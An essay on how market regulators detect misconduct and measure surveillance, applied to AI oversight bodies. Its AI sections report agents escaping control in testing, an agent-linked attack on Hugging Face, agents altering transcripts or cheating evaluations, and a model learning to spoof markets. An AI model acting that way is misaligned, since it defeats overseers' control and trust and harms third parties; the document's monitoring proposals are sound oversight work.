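The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) began looking at Jane Street in April 2024, after press reports about a US lawsuit in which Jane Street accused others of using its secret trading strategy. The hearings revealed that the strategy involved Indian options. SEBI set out its later analysis in an interim order of 3 July 2025, which appears in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025).

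SEBI's order against Jane Street is an unusually detailed public account of how analysts build a case from a mass of trades. SEBI examined 27 months of the firm's trading and found that 40% of its profit on index options came from Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. It ranked the trading days by profit on Bank Nifty options and kept the top 30. Options expired on 19 of those days, and a minute-by-minute review narrowed the 19 to 17. SEBI then added one day from its preliminary review, for a total of 18. It said that profits were a useful alert but no indication of illegality.

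SEBI chose the 18 days because Jane Street made high profits on them. This was a sensible way to find days worth studying, but it cannot show how often Jane Street traded in the same way and lost money. SEBI could strengthen its case by looking for the same pattern on ordinary days and at other firms.

SEBI's main example is 17 January 2024. That morning, Jane Street bought bank shares and futures worth ₹4,370 crore (a crore is ten million), or about $510 million at mid-2025 exchange rates. Meanwhile, it built an options position 7.3 times as large that would gain if the index fell. In the afternoon it sold nearly all the shares and futures at a loss, the index fell, and the options gained more than the shares and futures lost. The day's profit was ₹735 crore. Trading in the options was equivalent to 353 times the trading in the shares themselves, and the alleged scheme relied on this difference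 because a firm could move the index in the smaller market and profit in the larger one.

Some of SEBI's price evidence is weaker than it looks, because it shows that Jane Street bought aggressively but not how far it moved the index. For each Jane Street purchase, SEBI calculated how far the price was above or below the last trade, then added up the differences. ICICI Bank's shares fell by ₹6.45 during the morning, but the sum was plus ₹1,653 for Jane Street and minus ₹1,659 for everyone else. For the index, the sums were plus 49,048 points and minus 49,194, although the index opened that day at only about 46,574. Taken literally, these figures imply that the index would have fallen below zero without Jane Street. Trade prices constantly move between buyers' bids and sellers' offers, so any buyer who keeps accepting sellers' offers builds up a large positive total.

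Jane Street denied manipulation before India's Securities Appellate Tribunal (Bloomberg, 2026, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*) and has described its trades as ordinary arbitrage between shares and options. The 7.3-to-1 ratio fits that explanation poorly, because an arbitrageur normally keeps the two sides about equal. Jane Street's better argument is that the exchange and SEBI's own surveillance department had already examined its trading from January 2023 to April 2024 and found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). If Jane Street has described those reports fairly, different analysts reached different conclusions about its trading on 17 January 2024, which falls within that period.

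An earlier warning may help SEBI prove intent. In February 2025, the exchange sent Jane Street a letter, arranged by SEBI, telling it to avoid very large positions and certain trading patterns. SEBI says the firm was again running very large positions in May, which would be harder to call accidental after the warning.

SEBI barred Jane Street from the market in July 2025 and ordered it to hand over ₹4,843 crore, about $570 million. Fortune (2025) put the firm's trading gains in India at $4.3 billion over more than two years. SEBI lifted the ban after Jane Street put the money in escrow. The two sides then disputed what evidence SEBI must share. Jane Street wants order logs that include the traders on the other side, while SEBI says these are irrelevant because it has not alleged collusion. VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking 'absurd' amount of data* (2026) reports that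 SEBI's lawyer told the tribunal the regulator had already provided 10 gigabytes of data and Jane Street was stalling. The lawyer also said that SEBI was still investigating and had not issued formal charges or a final decision. According to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026), the tribunal heard the last arguments about the documents on 21 October and reserved its ruling.

### Alerts about AI systems

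An AI oversight body could run a similar process, but it would first have to decide what to look for. Spoofing leaves a recognizable pattern in the data, while dangerous behavior by a model can take many forms. Most of the relevant logs also belong to the developer. The best starting point is probably a few events that computers already record.

| Possible alert | Innocent explanation | How to check |
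|---|---|---|
| An agent in a test connects to an outside computer | The test allowed it | Find the command and compare it with the test's written limits |
| A transcript differs from the computer's own log | A fault in logging | Rerun the task with logs that the agent cannot change |
| A model's score jumps far above the trend | Real improvement | Use new tasks and read the transcripts for cheating |
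| A developer reports far fewer incidents than similar firms | Better safeguards | Apply one definition of an incident to every firm's logs |

The base-rate problem also applies to AI oversight. If serious misbehavior is rare, software that scans millions of transcripts will mostly flag harmless ones, and skilled evaluators will have to read them.

To confirm a finding, evaluators should preserve the exact model, its instructions, its tools and the state of the computers it used. Unlike investigators of a trading case, they can then rerun the task and change one condition at a time, for instance by removing a sentence that might have encouraged the behavior.

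Models do not behave the same way every time. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, evaluators who repeat the test 100 times will miss the misbehavior about 90% of the time. They would need roughly 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Failing to reproduce an incident is therefore only weak evidence that it did not happen, so the original logs remain important.

After confirming a finding, investigators must still decide whom to blame. The law does not treat a model as a defendant with its own intentions, and the messages OpenAI's agents exchanged before the Hugging Face attack do not show what OpenAI's staff intended. The same problem could soon arise at trading firms. If a firm trains a model to maximize profit and the model learns to spoof, there may be no e-mail or blueprint like Sarao's, because nobody asked the model to spoof.

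A breach of a specific duty is easier to prove because the investigator doesn't have to prove a motive. To enforce New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, for example, an investigator will need to show that an event met the legal definition, when the developer learned of it, and that no report arrived in time. The investigator can establish the dates from e-mails and system logs. A duty to test an agent's isolation before an experiment would work in much the same way, since an investigator could check whether the developer has a record of the test. Most disputes will be over the definition, so a regulator should publish worked examples of what counts as an incident.

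Cases like this tempt a regulator to pursue late paperwork while more dangerous conduct goes unexamined. A developer can report on time and still be careless. Testing rules should therefore require developers to identify what could fail and test for it, which Knight did not do.

### The suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have gone furthest against AI developers, mostly using old consumer laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 over ChatGPT's alleged dangers to the public, bringing ten claims with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General's complaint accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct", so the state will have to prove something about his state of mind. By mid-November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users.

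The break-in at Hugging Face led a coalition of 15 states to demand information from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Forkast reported that a letter of 3 August also told OpenAI to preserve evidence, including unreleased models, testing procedures and records of earlier incidents. It was wise to do this early because developers replace models quickly.

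California sued OpenAI on 16 November, just over four months after the Hugging Face hack and less than seven weeks after sending the company a subpoena. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, and that it made deceptive promises about safety (Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state moved this quickly largely because OpenAI had announced the incident itself and published a technical report.

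The most striking allegation is that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California's frontier AI law defines incidents much more narrowly, so the state is relying on its general ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The gap might be most of the case if a law had clearly required OpenAI to disclose every such incident. To show fraud under the general ban, the state must prove that the public was likely to be misled, but not that OpenAI intended to mislead anyone. OpenAI could reply that many of the incidents were trivial, or that it never promised to publish them all.

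The public nuisance claim against OpenAI looks harder to win. California must persuade a court that unsafe testing interferes with a right the whole community shares, and the known damage was limited. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets but did not affect its other customer-facing models or data. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. That is a fair objection to California's choice of defendant, but a weak defence if OpenAI's own statements were misleading.

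California is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued. If a court counted only the 53 or more undisclosed incidents, the total would be about $265,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication separately, which could make the penalty far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it is asking for a court order that would change how the company operates. The order matters most because it could require OpenAI to isolate and monitor its agents, which a fine would not.

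By early December, no suit over the Hugging Face attack or ChatGPT's safety was publicly known to have produced a judgment, a penalty or a court-ordered safeguard. The EU and the Federal Trade Commission were still gathering information. California had already used its subpoena to obtain a count of 80 incidents, which outsiders did not have before.

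## Whether surveillance reduces misconduct

Cases and fines are the easiest results of surveillance to count, but like alerts, they measure only a regulator's activity. Its capability can be measured by how quickly it can reconstruct an event and how many of its cases start with its own analysis. Investors need surveillance to result in less misconduct and fewer or smaller disruptions. Securities regulators publish a lot about their activity, a little about their capability and very little about these effects.

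Case counts can stay flat even when surveillance reduces misconduct. Suppose 1,000 traders manipulate prices every year and a regulator catches 5% of them, or 50. It then buys software that doubles the catch rate to 10%, and half the manipulators stop for fear of being caught. The regulator now catches 10% of 500 traders, which is still 50, although misconduct has halved. If the regulator had instead lost half its investigators, cases might have fallen to 25, and an official could have presented the fall as deterrence.

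### Enforcement counts and penalties

The SEC filed 784 enforcement actions in the 2023 fiscal year, according to Troutman Pepper's *SEC 2024 Enforcement Results* (2024). The number has fallen every year since, while the financial remedies ordered have fluctuated sharply.

| Fiscal year | All SEC actions | Standalone actions | Money ordered | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 583 | 431 | $8.2 billion | About $3.6 billion |
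| 2025 | 456 | 303 | $17.9 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 2026 | 348 | 235 | $1.095 billion | $860 million |

Single large cases explain most of the swings in the yearly totals. The SEC (2024) attributed about 56% of its 2024 total to one judgment, against the crypto company Terraform Labs. Terraform was bankrupt, and the SEC expected to collect little of the money, according to Reuters' *US SEC obtained record financial remedies in fiscal 2024, agency says* (2024). In 2025, $14.9 billion came from a Ponzi scheme case that the SEC had started in 2009 (Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026)). The adjusted figure for 2024 excludes Terraform. The 2025 figure excludes the Ponzi scheme case and any sums already covered by orders in other courts, and the 2026 figure excludes only such sums. The adjustments differ from year to year, but after them a record year becomes part of a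 steady decline.

Policy changes matter almost as much, because a change of chair can remove dozens of cases a year without any change in how firms behave. Under its previous leadership, the SEC penalized more than 70 firms in 2024 for failing to keep staff messages sent on unapproved apps. The current leadership counts 95 such actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since the 2022 fiscal year, says they showed no direct harm to investors, and calls them a misuse of resources (SEC (2026)). It has also dropped seven crypto cases.

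The totals also depend on what the SEC counts. They include routine actions against companies that have not filed their reports, which rose from 59 in 2024 (10% of all actions) to 84 in 2025 (18%). The consultancy Brattle estimated 308 actions for 2026, 40 fewer than the SEC reported. The Wall Street Journal called the 2026 monetary total the lowest in nearly two decades, but EconoTimes' *SEC Reports $1.095 Billion in Fiscal 2026 Ordered Relief* (2026) notes that the SEC sorted and offset its 2008 figures differently.

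Some of the 2026 decline had causes unrelated to policy or misconduct. Brattle's *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity* (2026) found only 92 new actions in the first six months of the fiscal year. It noted that the government had shut down for six weeks and that the enforcement director had resigned after about half a year in the job. The SEC had also just lost nearly a fifth of its staff.

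The CFTC's figures have the same problems. It brought 96 actions in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but monetary relief rose from $4.3 billion to a record $17.1 billion (GRIP's *CFTC publishes 2024 enforcement results showing $17 billion raised in fines*, 2024). The collapsed crypto exchange FTX accounted for $12.7 billion of that, with $8.7 billion in restitution and $4 billion in surrendered profits (CFTC, 2024). In 2025 the CFTC merged nine specialist task forces into two and closed about half of its open matters, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFTC Enforcement* (2026). New cases also slowed sharply in the first half of that year. A change of priorities seems a likelier cause than the CFTC having only two commissioners left, since it also had two in late 2021 and still brought many cases (Mondaq's *Shifting Enforcement Priorities at the CFTC and the SEC*).

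Very few of these actions involve trading algorithms. Investment advisers and fraudulent share offerings dominated the SEC's standalone cases in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The spoofing case the SEC highlighted in its 2025 results was against one Californian who had made about $234,000.

Alerts and tips are even worse measures. The CFTC penalized one firm partly because its surveillance software produced large numbers of false alerts (Mondaq's *Reaching the Finish Line*), so a rising alert count can result from a bad system. The SEC received a record 45,130 tips, complaints and referrals in 2024, but two people sent more than 14,000 of them.

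The share of cases that began with the SEC's own data would be more informative. Fortune's 2016 figure of 7% for insider trading is a rare example, and the SEC's annual results for 2024 and 2025 give no comparable figure. The SEC has a good opportunity to start counting these cases now that it has set up an Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics, which WilmerHale expects to spot anomalies earlier.

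### The FCA's market cleanliness statistic

Britain's FCA has tried to measure the misconduct itself. People who learn about a takeover in advance can profit by buying the target's shares, since the bidder usually offers more than the market price. If enough of them buy, the price rises before the news. The FCA publishes the percentage of takeover announcements that follow such a rise.

In simplified form, the FCA estimates how a company's shares normally move with the market, then subtracts this expected movement from the actual movement over the two days before a takeover announcement. It tests whether the difference is too large to be ordinary variation, and divides the number of takeovers where it is by the total number of takeovers.

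Suppose a company's shares usually rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. The market gains 0.5% over the two days, so the shares should gain 0.6%. They actually gain 6.6%, leaving 6% unexplained. If the unexplained part normally has a standard deviation of 2% over two days, this rise is three standard deviations and probably abnormal. If the FCA found such rises before 20 of 50 takeovers, the statistic would be 40%.

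The statistic fell from above 30% in 2006, when the series began, to 13.9% by 2014 (IR Impact, *Suspicious trading ahead of merger announcements drops to all-time low in UK*, 2015). It was 10% in 2018, 18% in 2019, 22% in 2020, 8% in 2021 and 25% in 2022 (FCA, *6. Delivering assertive action on market abuse*). In November 2024 the FCA added a measure of trading within the day to cope better with volatile markets, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The new method generally gives higher figures, which accounts for part of the jump after 2022.

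| Year | Takeovers after an abnormal price rise | Announcements after abnormal volume | Potentially anomalous trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 25% (old method) | 8% | 5% |
| 2024 | 37.8% (new method) | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 41.1% (new method) | 8.1% | 5.5% |

Much of the earlier movement may be chance, because the number of takeovers has fallen. If there were 50 takeovers a year and the true rate stayed at 20%, the published figure would still vary by chance between about 10% and 30% in most years. Four of the five values from 2018 to 2022 are in that range, and the other is just below it.

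The larger difficulty is false positives. Analysts and journalists sometimes guess the next target correctly, and investors who buy after reading their work have done nothing wrong. White & Case's *FCA finds evidence of unusual trading ahead of 38% of takeover announcements* found that press speculation or price movements had forced 40% of the announcements that opened UK bids in 2024. According to City AM's *FCA ‘concerned’ over number of takeovers leaked to press*, 38% of UK deals leaked between April 2024 and May 2025, compared with 31% of a worldwide sample. Leaking may be an offence, but a different one from insider trading. The FCA could help separate leaks from insider trading by also publishing the statistic without takeovers the press had already reported.

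The statistic also misses cases, since it covers only the two days before an announcement and a careful insider can buy earlier or in small amounts. Rosenfeld (2021), in *The Impact of Insider Trading on the Market Price of Securities*, examined recent American cases of known insider trading and found that in some of them the market had failed to detect the informed traders.

In 2015 the FCA said the long fall in the statistic suggested that insider trading had become rarer. When the figure rose in 2025, the FCA pointed to volatile markets, analysts and the media, according to MoneyAM, although it said that risks to market integrity remained. Such factors, rather than a drop in insider trading, could also explain part of the earlier fall, since markets were much calmer in 2014 than during the financial crisis.

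Two companion measures help. The first detects unusual trading volume before all kinds of price-sensitive news, not only takeovers, so its sample is much larger. In 2025 it flagged 154 of 1,898 announcements (FCA's *Market cleanliness statistics 2025/26*). The second identifies participants who rarely trade a share, suddenly trade far more in the direction of the coming news, and make a significant profit. Only about 0.5% of trading takes place in the sensitive periods this measure covers. The FCA considered 5.5% of that trading potentially anomalous in 2025, or roughly 0.03% of all trading.

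The participant measure is the best of the three because people trading on a newspaper report probably meet all of the measure's conditions less often than insiders do. All three measures rose in 2025, which is more worrying than a rise in one. None of them can show what effect surveillance had, because the FCA has no similar market without surveillance for comparison.

### Studies of surveillance and data analysis

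The most direct evidence comes from comparing exchanges. *Exchange Trading Rules, Surveillance and Insider Trading* (Aitken, Cumming and Zhan, 2013) uses monthly data from 22 exchanges in 17 countries, from January 2003 to June 2011. It measures surveillance with a confidential survey, scoring each exchange one point for every type of manipulation it monitored.

Their count of suspected insider trading resembles the FCA's statistic. For each company announcement, analysts compared the share's unexplained movement, from six days before the news to two days after, with its usual movement over about the previous 250 trading days. They kept movements of more than three standard deviations and excluded those that other news could explain.

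An exchange one standard deviation higher on the surveillance index had 67% fewer suspected cases relative to its number of trades. Each remaining case was at least 26% more profitable. The study's explanation is that insiders weigh the expected gain against the risk of getting caught, so closer monitoring deters small trades but not the most lucrative ones.

Multiplying the two effects gives a rough estimate that total suspected profits would fall by about 58%, with a third as many cases, each worth 1.26 times as much. With more detailed trading rules, there were about 23% fewer cases but at least 53% more suspected profit in each. This implies that total suspected profits rose by about 17%, so the number of cases alone is a misleading measure of the rules' success.

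The 67% figure is probably too high, because exchanges that monitor more also tend to differ from others in wealth, courts and market size. Aitken and colleagues controlled for many such differences, but cannot have captured all of them. Their strongest test used an EU reform that no single country had chosen, but it tested the effect of rules rather than surveillance. The reform was associated with about 26% fewer cases.

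The data also have problems. Staff at SMARTS, which sold surveillance software to exchanges, helped identify the suspected cases, none of which was proved in court. The study calculates its percentages from an average that is raised by a few exchanges with very high counts. Dividing by the number of trades could also create a false improvement, because algorithmic trading was multiplying trades, though the study reports similar results without dividing. The working paper uses the same coefficient, 0.169, to calculate the effect of surveillance and one of its estimates for rules, which may be a coincidence or an error. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Exchange Trading Rules Effective for Mitigating Insider Trading Activities?* (2015), a summary of the journal version, repeats the 23% figure for rules but gives no separate figure for surveillance.

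Even so, this evidence is better than what exists for the SEC's own tools. Researchers have used MIDAS data to study how markets work, but no known published study has tested whether MIDAS or the Consolidated Audit Trail reduced misconduct. It may still be possible to test the audit trail's effect, because brokers began reporting in five phases and a researcher could check whether suspicious patterns became rarer as each phase started.

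Larger rewards for whistleblowers can also deter insider trading, according to a 2024 study by J. Raleigh described in Monash University's *How whistleblowing incentives stop insider trading*. Tips can provide evidence of who passed information to whom, which trading data rarely contain.

### Missing fours in company earnings

The SEC's earnings-per-share initiative is a useful test of data analysis because independent research had already described the pattern the SEC was looking for. Companies usually report earnings per share in whole cents. A company that earned 13.4 cents reports 13, but if its accountants can raise that by a tenth of a cent, it reports 14. If many managers do this, 4 will be unusually rare in the tenths place of unrounded earnings per share.

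Crossing Wall Street's *Wall Street Loves to Round Up* reports that the digit four appeared 8.5% of the time, instead of the expected 10%, in nearly 489,000 quarterly results from 1980 to 2006. That is about 7,300 missing fours, or some 270 a year. *Quadrophobia* (2022), the journal version of this research, found that companies with a history of missing fours were more likely to correct their accounts later and to face SEC enforcement actions and shareholder lawsuits.

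In 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC had asked at least ten companies about accounting adjustments that might have raised their earnings per share. Its sources said that SEC economists had repeated parts of the study and found similar results (AlixPartners' *Four Is the Loneliest Number*). By August 2021 the SEC's EPS Initiative had led to three cases and more than $12 million in penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Continues to Scrutinize Earnings Management Through Its EPS Initiative*. The three companies had regularly met or just beaten analysts' forecasts before their earnings dropped.

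Three cases are few compared with the hundreds of fours missing each year, although a missing four does not prove an offense. A researcher could test whether the initiative changed behavior by checking if fours have become more common since the first cases in 2020. This would be easy because the results are public, but no one seems to have published such a test. Even a return to 10% might not mean that manipulation had stopped, because managers who know about the test could manipulate earnings in ways that leave the digits looking normal.

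Data can also lead to cases that fail. Cleary Gottlieb's *Potential SEC Inquiry Improper Rounding Up of EPS* describes one from an earlier initiative to find investment funds with implausible performance. After a judge rejected some of the charges against two executives of Yorkville Advisors, the SEC dropped the rest. A fair evaluation of a data initiative would therefore count the investigations it started and those that led nowhere, and report how the cases ended.

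### The disruptions of August 2015 and May 2022

On 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in China, US share prices plunged when the market opened. The Dow Jones index lost almost 1,100 points within minutes, and many exchange-traded funds fell much further than the shares they held. The SEC had MIDAS by then, but its staff still took about four months to publish their main research note, compared with nearly five months for the Flash Crash.

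Safeguards had changed more since the Flash Crash than the speed at which regulators could explain a disruption. Regulators had banned the stub quotes that let shares trade at a penny, and had introduced price bands for individual shares. If a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. Such halts occurred nearly 1,300 times on 24 August, in 471 shares and funds.

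The trading halts probably prevented some absurd prices, but they also caused problems. Traders who normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds could not do so while trading in the fund or some of those shares was halted. Some funds resumed trading, only to be halted again when their prices moved too far. The SEC staff's analysis documented this, and the exchanges later changed how trading resumes after a halt. Surveillance data helped them make that repair, although the data did not stop the disruption itself.

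On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares made a typing error and created a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the other $189 billion went through to a trading algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and Sweden's main share index briefly fell by about 8%.

Citigroup admitted the error within about a day, so the public learned the basic cause from the firm rather than from market surveillance. UK regulators took two years to publish their full findings and fine the firm £61.6 million. The bank's controls stopped more than half of the basket, but a single hard limit on basket size would have stopped all of it.

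In both events the outcome depended mainly on circuit breakers and firms' own controls, because they act within seconds. There have been too few large disruptions since 2010 to establish whether they have become rarer or smaller, and nobody can count the crashes that a control prevented. Surveillance is useful after a disruption, for identifying which controls failed.

### Measures for AI oversight bodies

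AI oversight bodies could avoid some of these problems by choosing their measures before they have a record to defend. The number of models they test measures activity, much as the SEC's case count does. Four other measures would be more useful, and the bodies could start on all of them with information from existing incidents and evaluations.

One measure is the number of days from an incident to an independent account. METR's account came 46 days after the attack on Hugging Face began. The count should start on the day of the incident, with separate dates for when the developer noticed it and when the developer told an authority, so that readers can see who caused a delay. The account also needs to answer the main questions. METR's agreement with OpenAI required it to leave out the safeguards, and a report with that omission should not count as complete, even if it is quick.

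Another measure is the number of faults that evaluators find before release and developers then fix. Outside testers have already found some faults that a developer then fixed. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the US centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day, and that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its biological safeguards. But the count could fall because models are safer or because testers are weaker. Having two teams test separately can help show which. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so its 15 are probably about half of the total, which suggests about 30 faults. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain. The true number is likely to be higher, because both teams will tend to miss the faults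 that are hardest to find.

A public body should also record the share of its evaluations that change a release decision. The developer would write down its release plan before seeing the results and again afterwards, and any delay, restriction or new safeguard would count as a change. A low share could mean that the models were safe or that developers ignored the findings, so the body should also publish the number of serious warnings it gave. It should list tests of already released models, such as CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, separately because they come too late to affect the release.

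Agreement between repeated tests shows whether the other results can be trusted, but the simple percentage can mislead when dangerous results are rare. Suppose two teams each test the same 100 models and each flags ten as dangerous. If they flag only two of the same models, they still agree on 84 of the 100, because both cleared 82. Publishing the overlap among flagged models would show that both teams flagged only two of the 18 models that either considered dangerous.

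| Measure | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days from incident to independent account | No regular figure known | No regular figure known | No regular figure known |
| Faults found before release and fixed | Some individual findings, no total | Some individual findings, no total | None known |
| Share of evaluations that changed a release | None known | None known | None known |
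| Agreement between repeated tests | Success rates over repeated runs in some reports | Some joint test reports, no agreement rate | None known |

AISI is the closest to publishing useful measures. It reported that two models took over the Zero Energy network in every completed run, which measures consistency, though only one team ran the test and on only one network. CAISI has the methods but has published less since the reported halt. The EU AI Office could have the best data, because the Commission has asked companies how many incidents they had and what they changed afterwards. The Office could publish totals without naming companies or revealing their secrets.

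None of these figures would show whether AI systems had become safer. Authorities would need to measure the number of serious incidents relative to how much people use AI agents. If incidents double while agents' total working hours triple, the rate has fallen by a third, even though the public will hear about twice as many incidents. Authorities must also define a serious incident the same way each year.
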